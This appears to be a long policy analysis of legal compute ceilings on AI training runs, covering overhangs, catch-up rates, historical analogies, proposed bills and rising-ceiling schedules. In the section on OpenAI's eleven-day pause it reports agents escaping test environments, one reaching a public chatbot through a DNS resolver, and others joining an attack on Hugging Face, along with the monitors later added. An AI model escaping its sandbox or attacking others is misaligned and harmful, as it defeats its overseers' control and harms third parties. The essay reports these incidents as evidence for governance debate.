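### Would a ceiling speed up research on methods?

Some people worry that the ceiling itself would lead to more such inventions. Developers who can't build larger models would put their people and money into getting more out of the permitted compute, and later apply the results to a huge training run.

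Stein-Perlman considered this objection in his AI Impacts post and found each version implausible. Staff who work on larger runs could move to research on methods, but he suspected their skills don't transfer that easily. He did not think companies were short of money for such research. And if a company could have improved its methods faster all along, it is hard to see why it hadn't.

Calero's estimate that the final run takes only about 10% of R&D compute supports the same conclusion. Even if a ceiling shrank the final run to nothing, the compute available for everything else would rise by only about 11%. Developers have also already shifted much of their compute towards experiments without any law requiring it. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes large companies putting a great deal of compute into experiments to find the best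 training methods.

So the extra research is probably a minor problem, and ordinary research that continues during the ceiling matters more.

### Catching up, or resuming at the old rate

The overhang measures how much larger the next run could be. The resulting model's improvement depends on how far progress catches up with the old curve. In Stein-Perlman's two extremes, it either catches up fully or only resumes at the old rate.

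One can put a number between these extremes. Let k be the share of the lost ground that developers quickly recover after a limit of T years:

jump = k × T years of ordinary progress

lasting delay = (1 − k) × T years

With a two-year limit, fivefold annual growth and k = 0.5, the first run after the limit is lifted is as useful as one five times the permitted size, and AI development stays a year behind where it would have been without the limit. If k is 1, the jump is the full 25-fold and the limit causes no lasting delay. If k is 0, there is no jump. Critics of ceilings who predict a full jump must also accept that a company can pause without permanently losing its lead, because it too would catch up. Two years of lasting delay, which some supporters promise, would require that no catching up occurs.

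The value of k depends first on whether a huge run works for a developer that has never done a medium-sized one. Stein-Perlman thought that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, but didn't know by how much. A 10²⁸ run was far out of reach when he wrote that in 2023, but it is now roughly what Hyperion could do in 100 days. There is some evidence that such experience matters. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many new methods that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' improvements in method.

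This obstacle would probably slow a jump but not prevent it. Developers under a ceiling could still run experiments up to the permitted size and use scaling laws to forecast the results of larger runs. Once the limit is lifted, a careful company might cover a 25-fold gap in two fivefold steps. Each step takes months of training and testing, so the jump would take perhaps a year, which is still faster than the old trend.

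Developers also need money and chips for a larger run. While a ceiling is in force, they might build data centres for customers across many sites, because they don't need one giant cluster if giant runs are illegal. They could still link several sites for one run or take chips away from customers, but both would cost them money. A company that earns money from every chip will hesitate to withdraw half of them for a run that may not pay off.

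Progress in AI also helps bring about further progress. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. They also attract investors and skilled staff, generate useful data and help with research. A limit weakens all of these effects while it lasts, so by the time it ends the world has fallen behind the curve it would otherwise have followed. Stein-Perlman concluded that full catch-up is even less realistic than the need for experience alone would suggest. He also noted one effect in the other direction. Alarming new abilities might lead the public or governments to restrain development, and a limit would postpone that reaction too.

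These effects are much stronger now than when he listed them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in twelve months to more than $40 billion. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also describes a study of contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, who completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

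A ceiling on single runs would only partly interrupt this loop. Companies would keep improving and selling their capped models, so revenue and AI-assisted research would continue to grow. A complete halt to AI research would weaken the loop far more. Therefore, k is probably higher after a narrow cap than after a broad one.

AI-assisted research could also make the jump larger. The first big model after a ceiling is lifted might be a much better researcher than its predecessors, and its developer could run copies of it on chips accumulated over years. It is unclear whether this would set off runaway progress in methods. Ho is inclined to doubt it because he expects a shortage of training compute to hold such research back, but an overhang would relieve that shortage. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a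 year. Progress that large would matter far more than the difference between a 6-fold and a 25-fold jump in training compute.

### Do chips keep improving during a limit?

All of these calculations assume that F keeps growing while the ceiling is in force. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* accepts this assumption for short limits. Calero expects a six-month pause to end with about six months' worth of unused progress in hardware and methods. But he doubts the assumption for something like a five-year cap on R&D compute. Chip makers improve their products largely by making them in great numbers. If slower AI progress reduced demand for long enough, chips would improve more slowly, and the overhang would grow less each year.

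Construction times give a rough idea of how long a ceiling must last to affect how much computing capacity gets built. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity that will exist in two years is already under construction or on order. A ceiling that began tomorrow would not stop much of it. Capacity in five years depends on decisions that investors have yet to make, and they would make them knowing about the ceiling.

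Epoch AI's analysis suggests that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to its lead time, meaning the time from planning a project to releasing the resulting model. Renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A project costing around $300 billion may need more chips than existing factories can make, and a new factory takes four to five years to build. Epoch AI estimates that these lead times could delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, even without a legal limit.

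Longer lead times matter because investors prefer to commit money in stages. They pay for a larger cluster, see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next one. A ceiling prevents the next model from being trained, so investors would have to pay for, say, a thousandfold expansion without knowing what even a tenfold one earns. Many would presumably wait. This is a good reason to expect F to grow more slowly the longer a ceiling lasts.

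However, Epoch AI admits that lead times can shrink, since xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and a government could pay to speed up construction. More important, a ceiling on single runs leaves companies free to buy chips for experiments and for serving customers. If customer demand keeps exceeding supply, chip factories will stay busy while the ceiling is in place.

Calero thinks such a shortage would reduce the overhang, because no chips would sit idle until the limit ended. That seems only half right, because the chips would still exist, and a company that expected a large enough gain from a bigger run could reassign them within weeks. A shortage makes the jump more expensive for the developer, while the largest possible run keeps growing.

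The exact end date could matter too. Epoch AI finds that the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar came in spurts. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two ceilings that last equally long could therefore leave quite different overhangs, depending on whether a new generation of chips arrived before the ceiling was lifted.

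### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If pauses generally led to jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched for them in a database of cost and production records for 135 technologies and in 21 case studies of technological progress, looking at several hundred graphs in all. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He counted this pattern as an overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, caused the pause, and inputs that had improved in the meantime caused the recovery.

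The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, drivers broke the record repeatedly within two years. But speeds didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed. Few people had put much money into the record, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner and more smoothly.

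Other cases failed one of Heninger's conditions. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up completely, but the stall had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three separate advances at once. Particle accelerators were similar, as each design reached its limits before another replaced it. The US government banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while general manufacturing methods improved. Heninger found no good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

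He also considered nuclear power, where costs were falling in the 1960s before tighter safety rules reversed the trend. If the earlier trend had continued, nuclear plants would now be a million times cheaper. Advocates of looser rules hope to make them ten times cheaper, so even they don't expect costs to return to anywhere near the old trend.

Heninger concluded that progress in AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban. He suggested that temporary bans rarely end completely, that investors and talented people leave a banned field, and that suppliers of the field's main input lose a customer. AI is one of the main markets for the chips used to train models, whereas makers of jet engines did not depend on racing drivers.

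His survey is evidence against treating a jump as certain, but it can't show that jumps are unlikely after a real pause. Very few of the technologies had a pause imposed from outside and then fully lifted, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. A reader suggested the naval treaties between the world wars, which restricted warships, as an example. The tonnage of the US navy then rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger replied that the data were unreliable and that the size of a navy depends mostly on how threatened a country feels. The example still shows that a frightened government can increase spending very quickly, and an AI limit might end because a government is frightened.

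A commenter on the AI Impacts blog raised a more basic objection. Progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops. Progress in AI might instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper whether or not developers trained larger models. Land speed records offer some support for this, since engines were the bottleneck and the record did jump.

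By the estimates above, improvements in chip performance per dollar account for a factor of only 1.49 in the fivefold yearly growth. Most of the rest comes from spending, which Heninger expected a ban to reduce. The objection would be very strong if chips were the main source of growth, but these estimates weaken it. However, a ceiling that lets companies keep selling models and running experiments would protect much of that spending, so Heninger's evidence bears more on long, broad bans than on a short ceiling for single runs.

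### Belrose's argument and Stein-Perlman's reply

The AI researcher Nora Belrose cited the overhang in 2023 as part of a wider case against pausing AI. She argued that engineers make any complex system safe by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If each AI system is only modestly more capable than the one before, researchers can do this repeatedly, with help from the previous generation of models. In a fast takeoff, where capabilities rise sharply over a short period, they may get no second attempt. Belrose thought almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such scenarios.

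She expected progress to be gradual by default and thought a pause would disrupt that. Most proposals did not restrict chip research, so chips would keep improving during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause and 256 times higher after a twenty-year one. If the pause ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. Phasing it out would help, but she argued that the compute legally available for training would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that politicians would manage a careful phase-out.

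Her figures are weaker evidence against short limits than against long ones. At the rate she used, two years of better chips give only a 1.7-fold jump, which developers have often exceeded from one model to the next. At the newer rate of 49% a year, the jump is 2.2-fold after two years and 54-fold after ten. Lifting a two-year ceiling would allow a dangerous jump only if spending had grown as well, and the first row of the table includes that growth.

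Stein-Perlman partly agreed with Belrose, but thought a rapid rise in training compute was less likely and would be smaller and less harmful. He thought the price of chips did not seem to limit training runs, since companies could have paid for far larger ones in 2023 and hadn't. He guessed that returns fall sharply when a run is more than about a hundred times the size of established models, or that engineers struggle to make so many chips work together. If either is true, cheaper chips alone would not cause a jump of that size. He added that without a pause, AI would speed up AI research, so a jump after a pause should be compared with a takeoff that is already accelerating.

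His remark about unused money is more out of date than the rest. Companies then had room to multiply their spending on a single run many times over, and they have since used a lot of that room. According to Epoch AI, worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and a sudden further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy. A jump in training compute through higher spending is therefore harder than it was in 2023, except where companies have already bought the chips for another purpose.

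The two also disagreed about how much a jump matters. Belrose cared most about having time with each new generation of powerful models. Stein-Perlman gave more weight to the total time before such models arrive, because he was more pessimistic about alignment and thought research on existing models was more likely to help with later ones. He would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. Someone who shares his view of alignment might accept the roughly twofold gap that a six-month ceiling leaves. A 25-fold gap would be much harder to defend on the same grounds, unless there were good reason to think developers would recover only a small part of it.

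## A fixed ceiling that ends on a date or a condition

A fixed ceiling is the shortest compute limit to write. One sentence can ban training any model with more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP before a certain date, but it leaves open most questions about how the ban ends.

### What the drafter has to settle

The level of the ceiling determines whom the law affects on its first day. A ceiling well above the largest training run so far would restrict nobody at first, while one well below it would forbid companies from training models as large as ones they already sell.

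A ceiling in FLOP also doesn't keep capability constant, because methods improve. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, legislators would have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP within two years to compensate. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "pause button" for large training runs, with an expert panel that regularly revises the ceiling. The panel would adjust it when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. They cite the EU's AI Act as a precedent, because the European Commission can update the Act's FLOP threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. But each time a panel lowers the ceiling, it adds to the overhang.

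Large runs take months, so the law also needs a rule for runs that are still going when it expires. If it counts only the operations done so far, a developer could start a huge run 100 days before the law expires, time it to reach the ceiling on the last day, and continue the next day. The first model beyond the ceiling would then arrive soon after the law expires instead of months later. The law can prevent this by forbidding anyone to start a run that they plan to take past the ceiling.

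If nothing replaces the ceiling when it ends, developers may go straight to the largest training run they can manage. A second, higher ceiling would make the jump smaller, and an audit requirement would at least ensure that someone examines the result. Writing the replacement into the original law is safer than relying on a future legislature to agree on one in a hurry.

### How ceilings end

A ceiling can end in several ways that its drafters didn't choose:

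| Ending | Who brings it about | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| The date in the law arrives | Nobody has to act | The whole length of the ceiling, though legislators may extend it at the last minute |
| The condition in the law comes true | Whoever judges the condition | Months if an agency decides in public, perhaps none if the developer decides |
| Repeal | The legislature | Usually weeks or months of debate |
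| A court strikes down the law | Judges | Hearings are public, but the date and the result are uncertain, and the ruling may take effect at once |
| Alarm about a rival | A government that repeals, waives or stops enforcing the law | Little or none |

Knowing in advance when a ceiling will end helps developers as well as regulators. A company that knows the date can buy chips, prepare its data and start the largest possible run that day. If a court ends the ceiling unexpectedly, the company may need weeks to move chips from serving customers to training. Still, a predictable ending seems much better, because safety researchers and agencies usually need more time to prepare than companies do. A drafter can guarantee some warning by requiring, for example, six months between the decision that a condition has been met and the end of the ceiling.

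No such clause would help much if a government became alarmed about a rival, because the government could change the law. It might also pay for a larger training run than companies would have attempted on their own. Political support for limits in the United States already looks thin. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that later that week Trump told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. A ceiling passed under a different president could end quickly if a Chinese company then took the lead.

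### What would end the limits people have proposed

The best-known proposal says very little about how its pause would end. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter quoted at length in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and they called on governments to impose it if the laboratories did not act quickly.

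"At least six months" sets the earliest date the pause could end, but not who would decide whether to end it. The ceiling's level is also vague, because nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it. A six-month limit on large runs might also have had little effect on some companies. Developers don't start a record-sized run every month, and one that was between runs could have spent the time preparing the next.

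The Senate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would set a different kind of limit by stopping the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws that meet a long list of aims. Among other things, these laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

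In practice the list of aims is not binding, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. But the ending would at least be public, and most of the new capacity would arrive gradually, because companies would need about two years to build a large site, by Epoch AI's estimate. The bill does not restrict training runs directly, but it limits growth in the largest run that developers could do. The drawback is that the moratorium restrains ordinary use of AI as much as training. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* objects to data-centre moratoriums for this reason, and because they would also restrict specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which pose little risk.

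In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill that is closer to a fixed ceiling. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

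This is a better ending than the letter's. US agencies normally publish draft rules and invite comments, so everyone would have months of warning. Model reviews would replace the pause, and the ban on superintelligence would still limit the jump when the pause ended. But the condition is easy to manipulate. An administration that dislikes AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving the rules unfinished, and one that dislikes the pause could end it within weeks by issuing token rules.

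The bill's scope is also uncertain. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives no FLOP figure for "advanced" development. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. Some models already on sale arguably meet that definition. If they do, the permanent ban would matter far more than the temporary pause.

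A condition can also be so demanding that nobody can declare it met. The findings of the data-centre bill quote a later call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to ban superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Such a ban would be unlikely to end unexpectedly, but its supporters would have to say whose consensus counts and who measures it.

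The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. 1,000 H100 chips running at 30% of full speed would reach the upper limit in about 39 days.

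This ceiling is far below the frontier. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 940 times as high, and Colossus 2 could carry out a run about 3,900 times the limit in 100 days. The agreement would therefore start with a larger overhang than a ceiling at today's frontier would build up in five years of fivefold annual growth. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want the limit to last until someone can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The coalition could change both levels along the way, and a council that initially consists of the United States and China would govern the agreement. The two governments could release the overhang slowly by raising the ceiling in small steps. But if relations between them broke down, the agreement could collapse in a crisis, with each government afraid that the other would train first.

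### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

No country has imposed a fixed ceiling, but OpenAI stopped its own frontier work twice in 2026. The second pause is a small example of a limit that ends on a condition. On September 20, an agent was taking a test that involved searching for information, and it wasn't supposed to have internet access. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot.

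Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped work on its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further by attacking it (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). During the pause, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI said it was still working towards that standard.

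The pause ended on October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had tightened security and barred internet access. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and having teams of models try to break out of their test environments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes monitors that watch all activity by these models and automatically pause the work if one reaches the internet. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. OpenAI did not claim its barriers were impossible to breach.

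The eleven-day pause was too short to provide much evidence about jumps, because at fivefold growth a year the largest possible run grows by about 5% in that time. The pause also set no compute level, since OpenAI stopped training and evaluation altogether. It is more useful as evidence about conditions for ending a pause. OpenAI tied the restart to a particular fault that engineers could find and fix, so the pause could end quickly and with a concrete result.

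But the company also judged for itself whether it had met the condition, and its record on that was poor. It had already paused for two weeks after thousands of its agents got out of a test environment in July and hundreds joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It announced better security in August, and about a month later an agent found another way out. Outsiders also had little warning of the restart. Reuters reported it on October 24, more than three weeks after the date OpenAI later gave for the end of the pause.

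### The case against a short, early pause

Suppose dangerous abilities first appear in a training run 1,000 times as large as today's largest, and the critical window covers runs from 100 to 1,000 times as large. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, developers cross the window in about 17 months. A six-month pause today delays the start and end of the window by six months, so researchers still get about 17 months inside it.

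This is Calero's main objection to six-month pauses, and he thinks the actual effect would be worse. After the pause, developers would move faster than usual while they used up the overhang. If they were still catching up when they reached the window, the 17 months would shrink. A pause does the most harm when it ends just before the window. If dangerous models are many years away, the burst of speed has time to fade before developers reach it. Stopping early also prevents everyone from learning where the window begins.

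The argument has merit, but it assumes that only time with advanced models is worth much. Even without a more capable model to study, legislators can write laws, companies can protect their model weights better and diplomats can negotiate. Half a year is useful for all of that if people use the time.

A pause in 2023 would probably have been early. It is much harder to be confident that a pause now would be, after a year in which agents repeatedly broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. If developers have already entered the critical window, a pause would lengthen their time in it. By the formula in the previous section, a six-month pause adds three months if developers then recover half of the lost ground. That gain is modest and comes with a jump inside the window, so even a well-timed pause would have to last much longer than six months to make a large difference.

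### How a ceiling erases a lead

A fixed ceiling stops the leading developer before it stops anyone else. Suppose the ceiling is 1 unit of training compute and the leader has just trained a model at that level. A rival can use half a unit, and both companies' capacity grows fivefold a year. The rival reaches the ceiling after about five months. From then on, neither has an advantage in training compute, although the leader may still have better methods and data.

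The leader would be ahead again as soon as the ceiling ended, because after a year it could train a 5-unit model and the rival only a 2.5-unit one. But customers pay for the models that exist now, so if the rival's are just as good, it can win revenue and investment, and the leader's advantage in chips may not last until the ceiling ends. With American rivals only a few months apart, even a six-month ceiling could remove most of the difference in size.

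If a fixed ceiling lets rivals catch up with the leading developer, the harm depends on who was leading. A careful developer could later have used some of its lead for safety work without falling behind. When the ceiling ends, several equal competitors also have more reason to hurry than one company that is comfortably ahead. Society loses much less if the leader was no more careful than its rivals.

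Developers the law doesn't cover can train past the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

Companies that pause alone face the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. OpenAI has since published *People must remain in control of the future* (November), which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

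### When a fixed ceiling is the better choice

A fixed ceiling is still sometimes the best option, such as when harm arrives abruptly. A rising ceiling works by letting people find problems in moderately dangerous models before anyone builds very dangerous ones. If a single step takes developers from harmless models to catastrophic ones, they never get to study a moderately dangerous model. Scher and colleagues choose a low ceiling for a similar reason. Nobody knows what size of training run would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

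Lifting a ceiling is also more dangerous when harm could arrive abruptly, which rules out most short ceilings. If the first model beyond the limit could be catastrophic, a six-month delay helps only if someone removes the danger in that time. The ceiling should then end when researchers have solved the problem, however long that takes, rather than on a set date.

A fixed ceiling also makes sense when there is no advance warning of danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where engineers know from long experience how aircraft fail. Tests of an AI model are designed to find dangers that somebody has thought of, so they can miss others. A compute ceiling limits both known and unknown dangers, at least roughly. But without signs of danger, regulators don't know where to set the ceiling or when to lift it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests to adjust the level and leave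 a large safety margin. This approach is more cautious, but it doesn't settle when the ceiling should end.

If preparation takes very long, a fixed ceiling can last through the years that matter instead of only postponing them. But a ceiling set at a single number won't stay effective for decades. If chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, they will give almost 3,000 times as much after twenty years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP now needs 1,000 H100s for 39 days. It would then need, for the same 39 days, chips costing about a third of today's price for one H100. Better methods would also let that run produce a much more capable model.

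Calero points out that a growing overhang makes a ceiling harder to enforce because more people can afford to break it and they gain more by doing so. A ceiling that lasts for decades therefore also has to slow growth in the inputs to training. Scher and colleagues would track new chips, concentrate existing ones in monitored buildings and restrict research on better algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add limits on chip production and eventually chips that enforce a FLOP limit themselves, though they admit that some of this hardware isn't ready. These measures would make the ceiling part of a permanent system of control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, make the United States lose its lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

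The most practical reason for a fixed ceiling is that a government may not have a better option ready. Audits need trained examiners and reliable tests, and a rising ceiling needs someone to choose how fast it rises. A fixed ceiling could take effect within weeks of an emergency, because developers already calculate the size of their training runs. Sanders and Casar would use a pause to halt development while the government builds a regulator.

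Such a pause should last no longer than it takes to set up the agency that will review models. California's SB 27 would allow eighteen months between the start of its cap and the first independent checks. If a federal agency took that long, the largest possible run could grow elevenfold before the agency reviewed its first model. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the agency a deadline and raising the ceiling in steps after it opens. The first models under review would then be two or three times as large as familiar ones, and the agency could learn from each before allowing the next.

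## A ceiling that rises on a schedule

A government that raises a fixed ceiling in steps after its new agency opens is already using a rising ceiling. It could also write the steps into the law from the start. The drafter then has to choose a starting level, a rate of increase and a rule for changing them.

### Two thresholds that rise every day

One of the earliest detailed proposals is *Compute Thresholds* (2023), a set of draft rules by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. He wanted to prevent accidents during training, before anyone releases a model.

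His rules sort training runs by size. Inspectors must oversee a run as it happens if it is above what he calls the Frontier threshold. Runs above a higher level, the Horizon threshold, are prohibited without special permission.

The inspectors would work for a government or an international body and have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, and a fixed fraction of the run's compute budget would go to this oversight. They could halt the run at any time if the model looked too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal. Developers could test smaller models after training, as long as they did so before the outputs reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

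Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, on a schedule set in advance. Dalrymple chose this to avoid a sudden increase in capabilities at the end of a pause. If a discovery let developers do more with the same compute, a neutral international board of experts could vote, through a formal but very fast procedure, to lower both thresholds. The board could also allow a run above the Horizon threshold, but only if a supermajority found the safety case convincing and every government in the agreement consented.

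He counts compute more strictly than any existing law does. A model's total includes the compute of every earlier model it descends from and of every model that generated some of its training data, back to September 2021. If a developer fine-tunes model X into Y, and then Y into Z, the compute for all three counts towards Z's total. Only a developer that starts from random weights and uses data that provably existed before September 2021 can skip this tracing. That exemption was more useful in 2023 than it is now, because the permitted data contains nothing about the past five years.

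Dalrymple also suggested weighting operations by number format. For example, a 16-bit operation would count as 1.2 standard FLOP and an 8-bit one as 1.0. On a chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit would use up the allowance 67% faster. He wanted the weights to reflect how much each kind of operation contributes to training, rather than how long it occupies a chip.

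The proposal doesn't give a number for either threshold or for the daily rise. It also leaves licensing, chip tracking and methods for verifying the count to later work.

### Where the ceiling starts

Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) does give numbers. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten. Nardo proposed that from 2020 to 2050 the largest training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 factors of ten a year, which is 58%:

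log₁₀(ceiling) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The ceiling rises from 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 to 10²⁶ in 2032 and 10²⁷ in 2037. Nardo modelled it on the target of limiting global warming to 2°C, as a goal people could share even if they disagreed about how to reach it.

The formula starts from the largest runs of 2022. Nardo chose a past date because, if the ceiling were based on the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would benefit from delaying the talks, and developers could rush through a huge run just before the deadline. But OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which was far over the limit and would not have been legal until March 2029. One reader objected that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until then. If governments adopted the formula today, the ceiling would start at about 1/150 of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

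A drafter could avoid much of this by writing a number into the bill, based on the largest run completed before the bill was introduced. Even so, a ceiling at Astra's size would start at about a quarter of what Colossus 2 can do. If the ceiling doubled every year while developers' capacity grew fivefold every year, their capacity would be about 26 times the ceiling after two years. A fixed ceiling that started level with their capacity would be roughly as far behind by then.

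Starting too high is also a problem, because it delays the ceiling's effect. A ceiling that starts at ten times the largest feasible run would restrain nobody for 30 months if it doubled every year, compared with 17 months if it stayed fixed.

### How fast it rises

A rising ceiling adds one term to the earlier formula for the overhang. If the largest feasible run grows g-fold a year and the ceiling grows r-fold:

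overhang after t years = log₁₀(F₀ / C₀) + t × log₁₀(g / r)

F₀ and C₀ are the largest feasible run and the ceiling on the first day. If they are equal, and the largest feasible run grows fivefold each year (g = 5) while the ceiling doubles (r = 2), the ratio between them grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After two years, developers could do a run 6.25 times the permitted size, compared with 25 times under a fixed ceiling. After five years, they could do a run about 98 times the permitted size, compared with 3,125 times. A rising ceiling therefore makes the overhang much smaller but doesn't remove it.

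| Yearly growth of the ceiling | Time for a tenfold rise | Gap after two years | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed) | Never | 25× | 3,125× |
| 1.58× (Nardo's target) | 5 years | 10× | 312× |
| 2× | 40 months | 6.3× | 98× |
| 3× | 25 months | 2.8× | 13× |
| 5× (no slowdown) | 17 months | None | None |

The best rate depends partly on how long developers' capacity keeps growing fivefold. A reader of Nardo's post argued that this growth has to slow, because spending on AI can't take up a growing share of the economy forever. Once spending levels off as a share of the economy, training runs could grow only as fast as chips improve. The reader wanted the ceiling to rise slightly faster than chips improve, so that the overhang would eventually close.

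Nardo's ceiling, which rises 58% a year, meets this condition, since chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year. But if capacity grew fivefold a year for five years and then only at the rate of chip improvement, the ceiling would take another 93 years to close the overhang. A ceiling that doubled every year would take about 16 years.

*an ai slowdown is better than a pause*, a LessWrong post, proposes a much slower rise, with the amount of progress seen in 2025 stretched over five to ten years. If a normal year means fivefold growth in training compute, the ceiling would rise by only 17% to 38% a year. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and last until someone develops superintelligence, so nobody would have to choose an earlier end date. However, chips improve faster than this ceiling would rise, so the gap between the ceiling and the compute companies could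 buy would widen every year, even if their budgets never grew.

### Ending without a jump

A limit can end without a jump in training compute only if the ceiling first overtakes the amount developers are able to use. The ceiling has to rise much faster than one might expect, because developers' capacity keeps growing in the meantime.

For example, a government might freeze the ceiling at 1 unit for two years and then raise it to match capacity over the next two. Capacity is 25 units when the freeze ends and 625 units two years later. The ceiling must therefore rise 25-fold a year to catch up, compared with the fivefold annual growth that the government originally wanted to slow. Catching up over four years would still require about 11-fold growth a year, and over ten years about 7-fold. The arithmetic supports Belrose's warning about phasing out a pause.

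After the two-year freeze, the government could instead raise the ceiling fivefold a year. Developers would then progress at the old speed but stay two years behind where they would have been without the freeze. This keeps the delay and avoids the jump, but only while the government keeps enforcing a ceiling that developers could exceed 25-fold.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests another way a limit could end. Training runs may eventually get so large that physical constraints, such as delays in passing data between chips, make bigger ones infeasible. If the ceiling rose slowly to that size, the overhang would disappear by itself. Nobody knows when that would happen, so a drafter can't rely on it to end a limit within a few years.

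### Correcting for better methods

A schedule in FLOP controls only part of the growth in effective compute. If the ceiling grows r-fold a year and algorithmic progress makes training a-fold more efficient:

yearly growth in permitted effective compute = r × a

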